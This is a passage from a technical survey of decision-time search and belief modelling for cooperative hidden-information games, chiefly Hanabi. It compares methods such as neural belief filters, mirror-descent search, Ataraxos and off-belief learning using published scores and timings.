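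The version of the theorem for several players also requires that the probabilities of the hidden state and private information, given what everyone knows, not depend on the players' earlier policies. This holds, for instance, if the players share all their observations. It fails in Hanabi, where the meaning of a hint depends on the policy behind it. The theorem therefore does not cover games in which players signal to each other through their moves, which are the ones where partners' policies make beliefs hard to learn.

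### Searching over belief embeddings

A particle filter is another way to approximate a belief. It keeps a sample of possible states and updates it after each observation. In Hanabi, a player could keep 10,000 hands and cross out those that do not fit the partner's moves. If each move ruled out half of them, about one would be left after 13 moves. The filter can duplicate the remaining hands, but it cannot recover a hand that it has lost.

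*Neural Bayesian Filtering* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, 2025) avoids this loss by storing the belief as an embedding, a list of numbers from which a network can generate new samples. To update the embedding, the program generates possible states from it, simulates the next step for each, weights the results by how well they explain the new observation, and condenses the weighted set into a new embedding. Each update draws a new set of states, so losses do not build up from one step to the next.

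Here too, the policy affects only the simulation step, so the filter can handle a new policy without retraining, as long as the resulting beliefs resemble those it was trained on.

Solinas and colleagues tested the neural filter on tracking moving targets with a single distance sensor. Their error score compares the predicted distribution of each coordinate with its true value, and lower is better. With one target, a particle filter with 32,768 samples scored 1.09 and the neural filter with 2,048 scored 1.28. With five targets, the particle filter scored 1.69 and the neural filter 0.93, although the neural filter took 12 times as long per step. A much simpler filter, which assumes a bell-shaped belief, scored slightly better than both at 0.90, but it gave the targets' true positions a lower probability than the neural filter did.

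They also tried four movement policies not used in training. With one target, the neural filter did worse than the particle filter on all four, and by the largest margin when the target followed the walls. The training policies rarely produced beliefs concentrated along walls. Hu and colleagues' model was similarly weak in positions the blueprint seldom reached.

*Belief Embedding Tree Search* (Solinas, Haluška and colleagues, October 2026) uses this filter inside a planner for a single player. Every node in the search tree stores one belief embedding, and adding a node takes one filter update. A policy network suggests moves, and a value network estimates how good each new position is, so the search needs no rollouts. Both networks take the embedding as input and train together with the belief model on games the planner plays.

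At the current position, the planner draws a possible state and tries every move from it with the same random numbers, then repeats this with other states. It combines the average values *Q*(*a*) with the preferences ρ(*a*), which come mainly from the policy network, in the formula

π(*a*) ∝ ρ(*a*) · e^(*Q*(*a*)/τ),

where a smaller τ (now a setting, not a history) gives more weight to the search. After training, the planner plays the move with the highest π(*a*).

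The embedding also has to capture how hidden variables depend on each other. Solinas and colleagues give the example of two cells that may each contain an object. Under one belief, exactly one cell is occupied. Under another, either both are or neither is. Each cell has a 50% chance of being occupied under both beliefs, but an action that is rewarded only if both cells are occupied is worthless under the first. They therefore added a part to the network that records how often each pair of variables takes each combination of values. In a Pac-Man game with hidden ghosts, a version without this part scored lower and cleared the maze less than half as often, even with an overall embedding twice as large.

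They compared the planner with BetaZero, which also learns but summarises its samples by mean and standard deviation, and with three planners that do not learn. In testing, all used the same number of simulations and samples per decision. The tasks involve a rover choosing rocks to sample, a player finding its position on a line with a light at one point, and Pac-Man in two sizes. The entries are average rewards with standard errors.

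| Task | Belief Embedding Tree Search | Its policy network alone | BetaZero | Best planner without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover, 15 rocks | 20.78 ± 0.09 | 20.65 ± 0.10 | 19.79 ± 0.18 | 21.45 ± 0.10 |
| Rover, 20 rocks | 14.97 ± 0.13 | 13.91 ± 0.16 | 11.30 ± 0.15 | 10.77 ± 0.20 |
| Light at 5 | 3.61 ± 0.10 | 3.77 ± 0.12 | 3.76 ± 0.15 | 3.08 ± 0.03 |
| Light at 10 | 13.01 ± 0.41 | 13.88 ± 0.28 | 14.43 ± 0.33 | 3.18 ± 0.40 |
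| Pac-Man, medium maze | 78.08 ± 0.54 | 72.42 ± 2.05 | 40.87 ± 3.26 | 54.20 ± 0.34 |
| Pac-Man, large maze | 78.95 ± 0.23 | 77.47 ± 0.46 | 69.87 ± 1.64 | 60.49 ± 0.71 |

The learned embedding helps most where the belief is complicated, as in Pac-Man and the larger rover task. In the task with the light, the hidden state is a single position, and simple summaries of the belief work as well or better. In the rover task with 20 rocks, the planners without learning had to run without some of the hand-made estimates they normally use, so that comparison favors the new method.

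Search in the large maze took about 2.3 seconds per decision on one graphics processor, compared with 24 milliseconds for the policy network alone. The network alone still beat every competing method in both mazes and in the task with 20 rocks. In these tasks, training had already provided most of the improvement that search could offer.

Solinas and colleagues tested only single-player tasks. They note that in games, the players' policies could enter the belief update the same way the rules do. One-sided search in Hanabi would be a natural first test in a game, since it is already a single-player problem.

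With the rover settings of 600 simulations and 256 samples, the tree search would need about 154,000 evaluations of the partner's policy per decision in such a game. Learned Belief Search needs up to 160,000 network evaluations for 10,000 rollouts of 16 moves. The two would take a similar amount of computation, but the tree search could plan several of the player's own moves ahead instead of one.

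## Can every player search without simulating the others?

Independent search takes little computation because each player searches only for the hand it actually sees. It fails because all the players change their moves at once while each still interprets the others' moves by the blueprint. In *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning*, Sokota and colleagues reduce this mismatch by keeping each player's policy close to the blueprint. Each player still searches alone, with beliefs that assume the blueprint.

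### Search as one more training step

The idea comes from how blueprints are trained. In self-play, a network estimates how good each move is if everyone follows the current policy, then shifts some probability towards the better moves. All the players' policies change in the same step, without any player working out how the others will change. This usually works because each step is small.

Sokota and colleagues treat search as one more step of this kind, applied only to the player's current decision. They call a search method and a training method *update-equivalent* if, for any blueprint and any situation, the search picks moves with the same probabilities the training method would give them after its next step. The oldest example dates from 1996, when Tesauro and Galperin observed that choosing the move with the best rollout average is one step of policy iteration, which switches completely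 to the move that looks best. SPARTA does the same, apart from its threshold.

To choose a move, Alice does the following:

1. She draws hands from the belief she would have if everyone had followed the blueprint so far.
2. She tries every legal move on each hand, with everyone following the blueprint afterwards, and averages the scores to get *Q*(*a*) for each move *a*.
3. She puts these averages and the blueprint's own probabilities into the training rule, which gives her new probabilities.

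The belief in step 1 is correct here because a training step evaluates the old policy, whereas in joint SPARTA it would be wrong because Bob may have searched. A belief model trained on blueprint games therefore supplies the right belief, and Alice never has to rerun Bob's search. She also doesn't need a public belief state, and she computes only for the situation she is in, however many hands Bob might be holding.

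### The mirror descent rule

The training rule is mirror descent, a standard optimisation method that charges a price for moving away from the current solution. Alice's new policy π′ maximises

Σₐ π′(*a*) · *Q*(*a*) − (1/η) · Σₐ π′(*a*) · log(π′(*a*)/π(*a*)),

where π is the blueprint. The first sum is the expected score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are equal and grows as they separate. The step size η sets the price, and a larger η lets the policy move further. The solution is

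π′(*a*) ∝ π(*a*) · e^(η*Q*(*a*)).

Suppose the blueprint plays one move with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2, and the second scores 0.1 points higher in the rollouts. The search multiplies the second move's odds, initially 1 to 4, by e^(0.1η). With η = 30 the factor is about 20, and the move's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.83. With η = 10 the factor is 2.7 and the probability rises only to 0.40, so the first move is still more likely.

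A move overtakes the blueprint's choice when its gain exceeds (1/η) · log(π(blueprint's move)/π(new move)). With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and η = 30, that is 0.046 points, close to SPARTA's threshold of 0.05. But SPARTA's threshold is fixed, while this one depends on how sure the blueprint was:

| Blueprint's probabilities | Gain needed, η = 10 | Gain needed, η = 20 | Gain needed, η = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
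| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.139 | 0.069 | 0.046 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.294 | 0.147 | 0.098 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.460 | 0.230 | 0.153 |

Mirror descent requires a larger gain when the blueprint rarely chooses an action, which is also when departing from the blueprint misleads Bob most. Suppose the blueprint gives a hint 20% of the time when Bob holds a certain hand, and Alice's search raises that to 25%. Bob then gets the odds of that hand wrong by a factor of 1.25. If the blueprint almost never gives the hint with that hand and Alice gives it anyway, Bob will nearly rule out the cards he is holding.

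The rule can't use a blueprint that always makes the same move in a given situation, such as SmartBot, because a move with probability zero keeps probability zero, however high its value.

### Why small steps are safe

The earlier example with hands X, Y and Z shows what the step size does. Bob always gives a hint if he sees X or Z, and he must choose between hinting and discarding if he sees Y. After the hint, Alice either discards or plays a card. Let *r* be the probability that Bob hints with Y and *p* the probability that Alice plays after a hint. Compared with a team that never does either, the average score changes by

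0.1*p* + 0.15*r* − 0.6*pr*.

The first two terms are what each player gains by changing alone. The last is the loss from both changing, and because it multiplies *p* by *r*, it shrinks much faster than the others when both are small. The team loses 0.35 points if *p* and *r* are both 1, but gains 0.019 if both are 0.1.

Now let the blueprint be the policy with *p* = *r* = 0.1. In Bob's rollouts, hinting with Y scores 0.3 points more than discarding, and in Alice's, playing scores 0.055 points more than discarding. If both take one mirror descent step at the same time, the results depend on η as follows.

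| Step size η | Alice plays | Bob hints with Y | Average if they draw moves at random from π′ | Average if they make the most likely move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (blueprint) | 10% | 10% | +0.019 | 0 |
| 1 | 10.5% | 13% | +0.022 | 0 |
| 10 | 16% | 69% | +0.053 | +0.15 |
| 20 | 25% | 98% | +0.025 | +0.15 |
| 30 | 37% | 99.9% | −0.032 | +0.15 |
| 50 | 63% | nearly 100% | −0.166 | −0.35 |

When the players draw moves at random, a moderate step nearly triples the blueprint's gain, but a step of 30 already does worse than the blueprint. Training would correct this at the next step, because once Bob hints often with Y, playing loses points and Alice's probability of playing falls again. Search takes only one step, so the step size has to be right.

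Making the most likely move works better here over a wide range of step sizes. Bob's gain is large enough to change his move, but Alice's is too small to change hers until η passes 40. In general, the two gains need not differ this much.

### What the theorem covers

Sokota and colleagues proved that the team's expected score cannot fall under these conditions:

- all players share one reward;
- the blueprint gives every move a positive probability in every situation;
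- every player updates its policy by mirror descent in every situation, using the exact values *Q*(*a*);
- η is small enough.

If the policy changes at all, the score strictly rises. The proof runs as follows.

1. Staying with the blueprint earns no gain and pays no penalty. The new policy does at least as well on the combined objective, so its gain, measured by the old policy's values, is positive.
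2. The size of the change is at most η times a constant that depends on the blueprint. A small η therefore keeps the new joint policy close to the old one.
3. The team's expected score is a polynomial in all the players' move probabilities, so its slope varies smoothly. Close enough to the blueprint, the direction that led uphill at the start still leads uphill.
4. The total change in score equals the slope at some point along the way (by the mean value theorem), and that slope is positive.

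The theorem doesn't specify how small η must be or guarantee that the players will find a better convention. In the two-by-two game from earlier, if the blueprint nearly always chooses A, a mirror descent step makes A even more likely, although the team would score twice as much if both players switched to B.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. Many training methods add a bonus for unpredictable play, weighted by α. When such training fully converges, the log-probability of each move *a* equals *Q*(*a*)/α plus a constant. Another mirror descent step then sharpens the ranking of moves without changing the top one. If so, search gains points where the network has not converged or has misjudged a position, which is still common in a game as large as Hanabi.

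The Hanabi experiments depart from the theorem in several ways. The values are estimates from 10,000 sampled hands and a learned belief model. The players make the most likely move under π′ instead of drawing from it, so any change is a complete switch to another move, not a small shift in probability. And η is set to 20 because that value works. The theorem gives a reason to use the method, but the evidence that it improves play in Hanabi is experimental.

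*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* had already applied the same formula to Hanabi in 2021, with a blueprint that imitates people. The paper did not connect the formula to a training step or prove that the formula improves play.

### Seconds per move

Sokota and colleagues trained a blueprint with PPO, a common learning method that outputs move probabilities. To make the searches comparable, they picked a version that scored 24.24, about the same as the Q-network used in earlier search experiments (24.23). They then trained a belief model as Hu and colleagues had done.

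Mirror descent search differs from one-sided search with that belief model in three ways. Every player searches, and each makes the top move of the updated policy instead of the move with the best rollout average. Mirror descent search also skips the check, used in both SPARTA and fine-tuning, that the search's choice beats the blueprint by some margin. That check can take a lot of computation and usually fails, so the older methods follow the blueprint on all but a handful of turns.

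These are the results in standard two-player Hanabi:

| Method | Who searches | Beliefs | Seconds per move | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARTA | One player | Exact | 3 | 24.57 ± 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning | One player | Exact | 35 | 24.59 ± 0.02 |
| SPARTA | Both, jointly | Exact | 450 | 24.61 ± 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning | Both, jointly | Exact | 180 | 24.62 ± 0.03 |
| SPARTA | One player | Learned | 1 | 24.52 ± 0.02 |
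| Mirror descent search | Both, separately | Learned | 2 | 24.62 ± 0.02 |

Mirror descent search matches the joint methods' scores while taking one ninetieth as long as fine-tuning and less than one two-hundredth as long as joint SPARTA. The fairest comparison is with the method in the row above it, which uses the same blueprint and the same kind of belief model. Mirror descent search scores 0.10 points higher than that method, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors.

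The lead also shows how much step size matters. When Hu and colleagues let both players search separately with learned beliefs and SPARTA's fixed threshold, the second searcher lowered the score. Mirror descent search has the same inaccurate beliefs, but the second searcher raises its score. The most likely reason is its sliding threshold, although the two experiments also used different blueprints.

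Some of the times in this comparison differ from those Fickinger and colleagues reported for their own experiments. They reported 4 seconds for one-sided SPARTA and 69 or 88 for one-sided fine-tuning, while Sokota and colleagues list 3 and 35. The 450 seconds for joint SPARTA are also hard to explain, because Fickinger and colleagues limited its range so that it would run about as fast as joint fine-tuning. The two papers give identical scores, so the runs are probably the same, and the difference in times is unexplained. The main result holds either way, because even the smallest published time for a joint method is 90 times that of mirror descent search.

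This approach also saves rollouts compared with joint SPARTA. At 10,000 rollouts per move, a 60-turn game takes 600,000, about four times as many as one-sided SPARTA needs with pruning. Joint SPARTA took 180 million at the highest limit that Lerer and colleagues tested.

### Seven cards and the step-size curve

The advantage should be larger when players have more private information. The seven-card game, which is too large for exact beliefs or joint SPARTA, tests this.

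| Method | Who searches | Beliefs | Seconds per move | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | One player | Learned | 35 | 24.14 ± 0.04 |
| Fine-tuning | One player | Learned, retrained during play | 100 | 24.18 ± 0.03 |
| Fine-tuning | Both, jointly | Learned, retrained during play | 310 | 24.18 ± 0.03 |
| SPARTA | One player | Learned | 1 | 24.17 ± 0.03 |
| Mirror descent search | Both, separately | Learned | 2 | 24.28 ± 0.02 |

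Mirror descent search scores 0.10 points higher than joint fine-tuning, a gap of nearly three standard errors, and takes 2 seconds instead of 310. Its lead over one-sided SPARTA is about the same size. The table omits an earlier one-sided search by Hu and colleagues, which averaged 24.26 ± 0.01 from a blueprint with practically the same score. Having both players search improves on that average by 0.02 points, which is within the noise.

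Sokota and colleagues tested the step size η in the seven-card game. The score rises with η to a peak and then falls. Very small steps leave most of the blueprint's mistakes in place. Very large steps take the players so far from the blueprint that their beliefs no longer match how their partner plays, and the team can score lower than the blueprint. The toy example above produces a curve of the same shape. In practice, somebody has to tune η for each game by playing test games.

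### Ataraxos

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, by Sokota and colleagues, describes Ataraxos, the current version of this approach. The paper was first released in November 2025 and revised in October 2026. Ataraxos has a network that proposes moves and predicts the outcome, a belief network trained on the finished player's games, and a search that performs one more damped training step.

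"Damped" refers to how training balances the strength of a bonus for unpredictable play with the size of each update (the learning rate). Both start large and shrink together. Large updates with a weak bonus can make the players' policies cycle in games with hidden information, while a strong bonus throughout would leave the final policy too random. In the Hanabi version, the learning rate falls towards zero over 10 million updates, but the bonus falls by only about a fifth.

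For each Hanabi team size, the move network trained for two days and the belief network for one day, each on a single Nvidia L40 graphics processor. Both networks copy the design of Hu and colleagues and have between 6 and 7.4 million parameters. During play, the search simulates 10,000 games to the end, with the simulated players always making the move network's top choice. It uses the same sampled hands for every candidate move, and its step size is 30.

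Because no player simulates another's search, the method extends to larger teams without the explosion that confines joint SPARTA to two players. Each extra searcher just searches on its own turns. Sokota and colleagues tested every possible number of searchers over 10,000 games each:

| Players | Nobody searches | One | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.454 | 24.614 | 24.654 | | | |
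| 3 | 24.612 | 24.780 | 24.837 | 24.863 | | |
| 4 | 24.466 | 24.683 | 24.776 | 24.821 | 24.852 | |
| 5 | 23.485 | 24.008 | 24.213 | 24.340 | 24.393 | 24.410 |

Every added searcher raises the average score. The standard errors are between 0.005 and 0.012, so only the last increase in the five-player game, 0.017 points, could be due to chance. When Lerer and colleagues tried independent search, the score fell once a second player joined, so this steady rise is good evidence that small steps solve the problem in practice.

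The next table gives the total gain and how much of it comes from a single searcher.

| Players | Gain when everyone searches | Share from the first searcher | Perfect games: nobody, one, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.200 | 80% | 69.6%, 75.7%, 77.5% |
| 3 | 0.251 | 67% | 77.6%, 84.8%, 89.9% |
| 4 | 0.386 | 56% | 68.5%, 77.7%, 88.4% |
| 5 | 0.925 | 57% | 26.8%, 39.2%, 58.1% |

In a five-player team, a single searcher makes a fifth of the moves but provides more than half of the gain from everyone searching. Having the other players search too adds 0.04 points with two players, about what joint SPARTA added to a strong blueprint, but 0.17 with four players and 0.40 with five. The share of perfect games depends even more on the whole team searching. With five players, the first searcher accounts for only 40% of the increase. So the case for having everyone search is weak in the two-player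 game, where most of the research has been done, and much stronger in larger teams.

### Who holds the record

Sokota and colleagues report a new state of the art for every team size, with statistical significance. That depends on which earlier results count.

For two players, the Ataraxos paper reports a lead over joint fine-tuning of only about one standard error in average score and one and a half in perfect games. It does not mention that Hu and colleagues had already reached 24.66 ± 0.01 in 2021, with exact beliefs and one searcher. Ataraxos matches that score, at 24.654 ± 0.007, without exact beliefs, while Hu and colleagues' searcher averaged 24.62 with learned ones.

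For three to five players the comparison is with the networks of Forkel and colleagues, which do not search and whose training aimed mainly at getting separately trained partners to play well together. Grooten and colleagues had listed a different program as the best in 2022, the hat-coding program with one SPARTA searcher. Against the strongest of these rivals, Ataraxos stands as follows:

| Players | Ataraxos, everyone searching | Strongest rival | Rival's score |
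|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.654 (77.5% perfect) | Fan and Farina's network, no search | 24.78 (84.7%) |
| 3 | 24.863 (89.9%) | Hat-coding, one searcher | 24.83 (85.9%) |
| 4 | 24.852 (88.4%) | Hat-coding, one searcher | 24.96 (96.4%) |
| 5 | 24.410 (58.1%) | Hat-coding, one searcher | 24.94 (95.5%) |

Ataraxos leads by about four standard errors with three players, but with four and five it is well behind a hand-written code from before 2020. The five-player gap of half a point is larger than any gain from adding search to a good two-player blueprint. Self-play training has evidently not produced signals as efficient as hat-coding, and a search that stays close to its blueprint can't find them either.

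Another learned program may be ahead with four players. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (2024) reports an average score of 24.91 and 91% perfect games, against an average of 23.81 for SAD. Since 23.81 is SAD's four-player average, the paper's result is probably for four players too.

Fan and Farina's network, which does not search, holds the record in the two-player game. Its lead over Ataraxos is more than three times what Ataraxos gained from its second searcher.

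### Games with far more hidden information

Stratego shows how far the approach extends beyond games like Hanabi, which are small enough for exact beliefs. Ataraxos won 15, drew 4 and lost 1 of its 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Training for Stratego cost less than $8,000. Search takes 1.26 seconds per move and adds 123 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two games in three against the same network without search.

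Stratego also provides the clearest test of the penalty for leaving the blueprint. Ataraxos rated 2218 with the chosen penalty, 2160 with a penalty two and a half times as large, and 1733 with none, compared with 2095 for the network alone. Sokota and colleagues attribute the drop without a penalty to the search exploiting quirks of its own network that real opponents don't share. Replacing the learned belief with one that assumes random play lowered the rating to 2148, which kept a little under half of the gain from search.

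In the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, two "peasants" play as a team against one "landlord". Ataraxos beat PerfectDou, the strongest earlier program, by 0.199 ± 0.015 points per deal, and its network won by 0.152 ± 0.004 without search. Sokota and colleagues suggest that search helps the peasants most, by improving their coordination. Against the plain network, however, search gained the peasants 0.12 points and the landlord about 0.10, each with a standard error of nearly 0.04, so the difference could be due to chance.

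## What if the partner does not follow the agreed policy?

Every search method described so far relies on a blueprint that all the players know. A player shares no blueprint with a stranger, whether a person or a separately trained program. If the player still uses its own blueprint to interpret the stranger's moves, it will draw false conclusions about its own cards.

In the earlier example with hands X, Y and Z, Alice's blueprint says that Bob gives a certain hint only when she holds X or Z. Suppose she plays with a stranger who gives that hint only when she holds Y. When Alice holds Y and hears the hint, she rules out Y and plays a card, which loses the team 2 points. She would make the same mistake if she used a belief model trained on her blueprint's games.

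*Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2022) tested 13 copies of SAD that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Each copy averaged 23.97 points when paired with itself, but pairs of different copies averaged 6.26. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives an average of only 2.52 for pairs of SAD copies from the same source. Neither paper explains why the two averages for mixed pairs differ, but in both tests the teams lost most of their points.

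People misread programs too. Fukushima and colleagues looked at plays of cards that no hint had pointed to, and calculated the chance of failure from literal information alone. In human pairs, the calculated chance was 68.5%, but only 22.3% of these plays failed. When people played with three rule-based programs, the calculated chance was 72.2%, and 84.3% failed. The people probably saw signals that the programs had not sent.

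*Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) uses formal logic to show that it is not always enough for Bob to know Alice's policy. Alice must also know that he knows it before she can safely make a move that depends on his inference. With a stranger, either condition may fail.

### Beliefs trained on many partners

Muglich and colleagues trained a belief model on games played by several policies instead of one. Such a model can infer a partner's convention from the partner's earlier moves. Suppose half the training partners give the hint for X and Z, and the other half only for Y. After one hint, the three hands keep their original probabilities, so Alice expects to lose half a point by playing and discards instead. If she later learns that she held Y, she can conclude that this partner gives the hint only for Y.

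Besides the SAD copies, the experiments used 12 policies trained with Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary choices such as which colour means "play". These policies averaged 16.88 points when paired with each other. Belief models trained on several policies predicted the cards in an unfamiliar policy's games almost as well as a model trained on that policy.

They then trained a player to work well with six of the policies and tested it with policies it had not trained with. One version of the player also received the belief network's internal summary of the game. For each move, search drew hands from a belief model and simulated 200 games, with partners picked at random from the six training policies. The standard errors in the table are between 0.8 and 1.2 points.

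| Unfamiliar partners | Player | No search | Search, beliefs from one policy | Search, beliefs from six policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | Without belief summary | 10.29 | 11.32 | 12.01 |
| SAD | With belief summary | 12.36 | 12.03 | 12.47 |
| Other-Play | Without belief summary | 17.49 | 17.81 | 18.31 |
| Other-Play | With belief summary | 18.30 | 17.99 | 18.41 |

For the player without the summary, search did better when its beliefs came from six policies rather than one. The evidence for this is moderate (*p* ≈ 0.08 with SAD partners and 0.04 with Other-Play partners). For the player with the summary, search added about 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. With unfamiliar SAD partners, even the best combination scored only about half of what a SAD copy scores with itself.

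### Search that stays close to human play

With people as partners, exact beliefs can fail completely, because one unexpected move may rule out every hand. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, therefore used learned beliefs in a method called piKL3. It has three steps:

1. **Model people.** A network learned to imitate about 235,000 two-player games from the website Board Game Arena. It predicted 63.6% of human moves and averaged 19.72 points with itself. Search then improved its moves using the mirror descent formula, with λ = 1/η as the penalty for leaving human play. Varying λ produced players of different strengths. A second network learned from 250,000 of these games, which took 500 graphics processors 42 hours to generate. It averaged between 21.81 and 22.66, depending on λ.
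2. **Train a partner for that model.** Another network learned to play well with the second one, with a small bonus for moves that people would make.
3. **Search during play.** The program runs 5,000 rollouts per move with λ = 2. Its belief model comes from games between the trained partner and a model of human play.

The penalty in the last step is large. If the network gives one move a probability of 0.8 and another 0.2, the second must score 2.8 points more in the rollouts to be chosen. Mirror descent search with η = 20 requires a gain of only 0.07. With the larger penalty, search corrects only serious mistakes, which are most likely in positions that were rare in training.

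Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with human experts and with a baseline trained to play with the plain imitation network. Each of 56 testers played with all three partners in random order, without talking beforehand. Made-up names and artificial delays hid which partners were programs.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the baseline | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
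| 17 beginners | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

Both programs scored higher than the human experts overall, but the groups are small and the standard errors are large. Expert testers did best with other experts, who tend to know the same published conventions. The baseline had averaged 23.19 with the imitation network, over six points more than with the testers, so a program's score with an imitation of people can greatly overstate its score with real people.

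In a second test, experts alternated between the two programs for up to 20 games. With piKL3, they averaged 22.23 ± 0.52 points and played 31.9% of their games perfectly, compared with 21.21 ± 0.59 points and 22.5% with the baseline. The *p*-value is 0.097 for the difference in scores and 0.058 for the difference in perfect games. Hu and colleagues did not test the three steps separately, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from search.

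Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) offers programs trained on human games as substitutes for human partners. Researchers can test against these programs only through a controlled server. The challenge also includes 3,079 human games, a number kept small to encourage methods that need little data.

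### A policy that needs no conventions

Off-belief learning changes the blueprint itself. During training, a player interprets all past moves as if a fixed policy π₀ had made them, but assumes that everyone will follow the new policy π₁ from then on. At the first level, π₀ chooses moves at random. A hint from a random player carries almost no information beyond its literal content, so π₁ cannot depend on hidden meanings. Hints are still useful, because a sensible partner will act on their literal content.

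After a history τ, the new policy is

π₁(*a* | τ) ∝ e^(*Q*(*a*)/*T*),

where *Q*(*a*) is the expected score from making move *a* and then following π₁, averaged over hidden states drawn from the belief that π₀ implies. A smaller *T* favours the best move more strongly. Hu, Lerer and colleagues proved that π₀ and *T* determine π₁ uniquely in games where players take turns. Separately trained copies should therefore agree without having met. The result does not hold when players move at the same time, as in the earlier two-by-two game, unless the training method puts their moves in some order.

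In the smallest example in "Off-Belief Learning", Alice sees a pet, either a cat or a dog, that is hidden from Bob. She can switch on a lamp for free, lose 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or leave and gain 1 point. If she stays, Bob can guess the pet, which wins or loses 10 points, or leave and gain 0.5. Ordinary training teaches each team a lamp code that earns 10 points, but half the teams use the opposite code, so players from different teams score 10 if their codes match and −10 if they don't. Under off-belief learning, Bob learns nothing from the lamp, so Alice removes the barrier and the team earns 5 points, whichever separately trained copy plays Bob.

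For Hanabi, they first trained a belief model on random games. At each training move, the program drew a possible hand from this model, simulated the partner's reply to the move, and learned from the simulated result. Level 2 repeats this with level 1 as π₀, and so on. The table shows average two-player scores.

| Policy | With itself | With a separately trained copy | With a network that imitates people |
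|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

A team at level 1 can score about 21 points with almost no conventions, so conventions add three to four points to the best programs' scores. Teams at higher levels recover most of those points because players at each level can rely on what a player at the level below would do.

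Fukushima and colleagues measured this change in the released policies. Based only on the literal content of hints, the cards that level 1 played had a 7.8% chance of failing, and 6.3% failed. At level 5 the calculated chance was 24.1%, but only 2.4% failed. The higher levels make plays that look risky because they can infer more from a partner's hints.

Even level 4 scores about seven points lower with the imitation network than with itself. Hu, Lerer and colleagues point out that the hierarchy also doesn't let a policy adapt to a particular partner during a game.

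### Why more accurate beliefs may not help a team

In larger teams, the number of mistaken beliefs matters less than whether the players make the same mistakes. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested this in four-player Hanabi by giving every player a secret dialect. In dialect A, a colour hint means "play the newest card I pointed to" and a rank hint means "keep these cards". Dialect B reverses the two. Players have to hint in the receiver's dialect, so each player holds a belief about the dialects of three teammates.

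Teams without these beliefs gave only hints that were safe in both dialects and scored 11.1 to 13.2 points. Teams with correct beliefs scored 18.3 to 20.0. Beaumaster and Schrater report the benefit for all other teams on a scale where 0 is the score without beliefs and 1 is the score with correct ones, a difference of roughly seven points.

They then made beliefs wrong at a chosen rate. In some teams, each player's errors were separate, while in others all three observers of a teammate had the same belief, right or wrong. With five lives, acting on beliefs helped above 62% accuracy if errors were separate, but only above 73% if they were shared. At 70% accuracy, acting on beliefs would therefore help a team with separate errors and harm one with shared errors. With two or more lives, sharing errors removed 17% to 35% of the benefit, or roughly one to two and a half points.

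This is because teammates can cover for each other when their errors are separate. Suppose three observers each misread Bob 20% of the time, and the team loses an important card only if all three misread him. This happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time with separate errors and 20% of the time with shared errors. Shared errors do less harm when a single misreading is enough to cause the damage, because at least one observer is wrong 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time with separate errors but still only 20% with shared ones. With one life, a misreading can end the game, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

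Beaumaster and Schrater also tested a Bayesian program that worked out each player's dialect from how that player responded to hints. All players saw the same evidence, so they made the same errors. In two cases where the program's accuracy was above the level needed to break even if players had made separate errors, the team scored 0.23 below a team without beliefs, or about a point and a half. Players did better with the simple precaution of withholding dialect-dependent hints from teammates whose dialects they did not yet know, which gained at least 0.30 in all 30 conditions tested.

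Methods based on a public belief state give all players the same belief by design. This is harmless when the belief is exact, but if the partner is unfamiliar, everyone would probably misread them in the same way.

Language models also make the same errors as each other. Five models read the first two rounds of 250 games and named each player's dialect. The table covers only teammates who had received a hint, because a hint is the only evidence about a dialect. The last column gives the number of independent observers who would all be wrong as rarely as the models were.

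| Model | One copy wrong | All three copies wrong | Expected if errors were separate | Equivalent independent observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32.4% | 15.8% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.0% | 12.6% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 11.7% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 12.5% | 9.0% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.5% | 9.0% | 0.15% | 1.11 |

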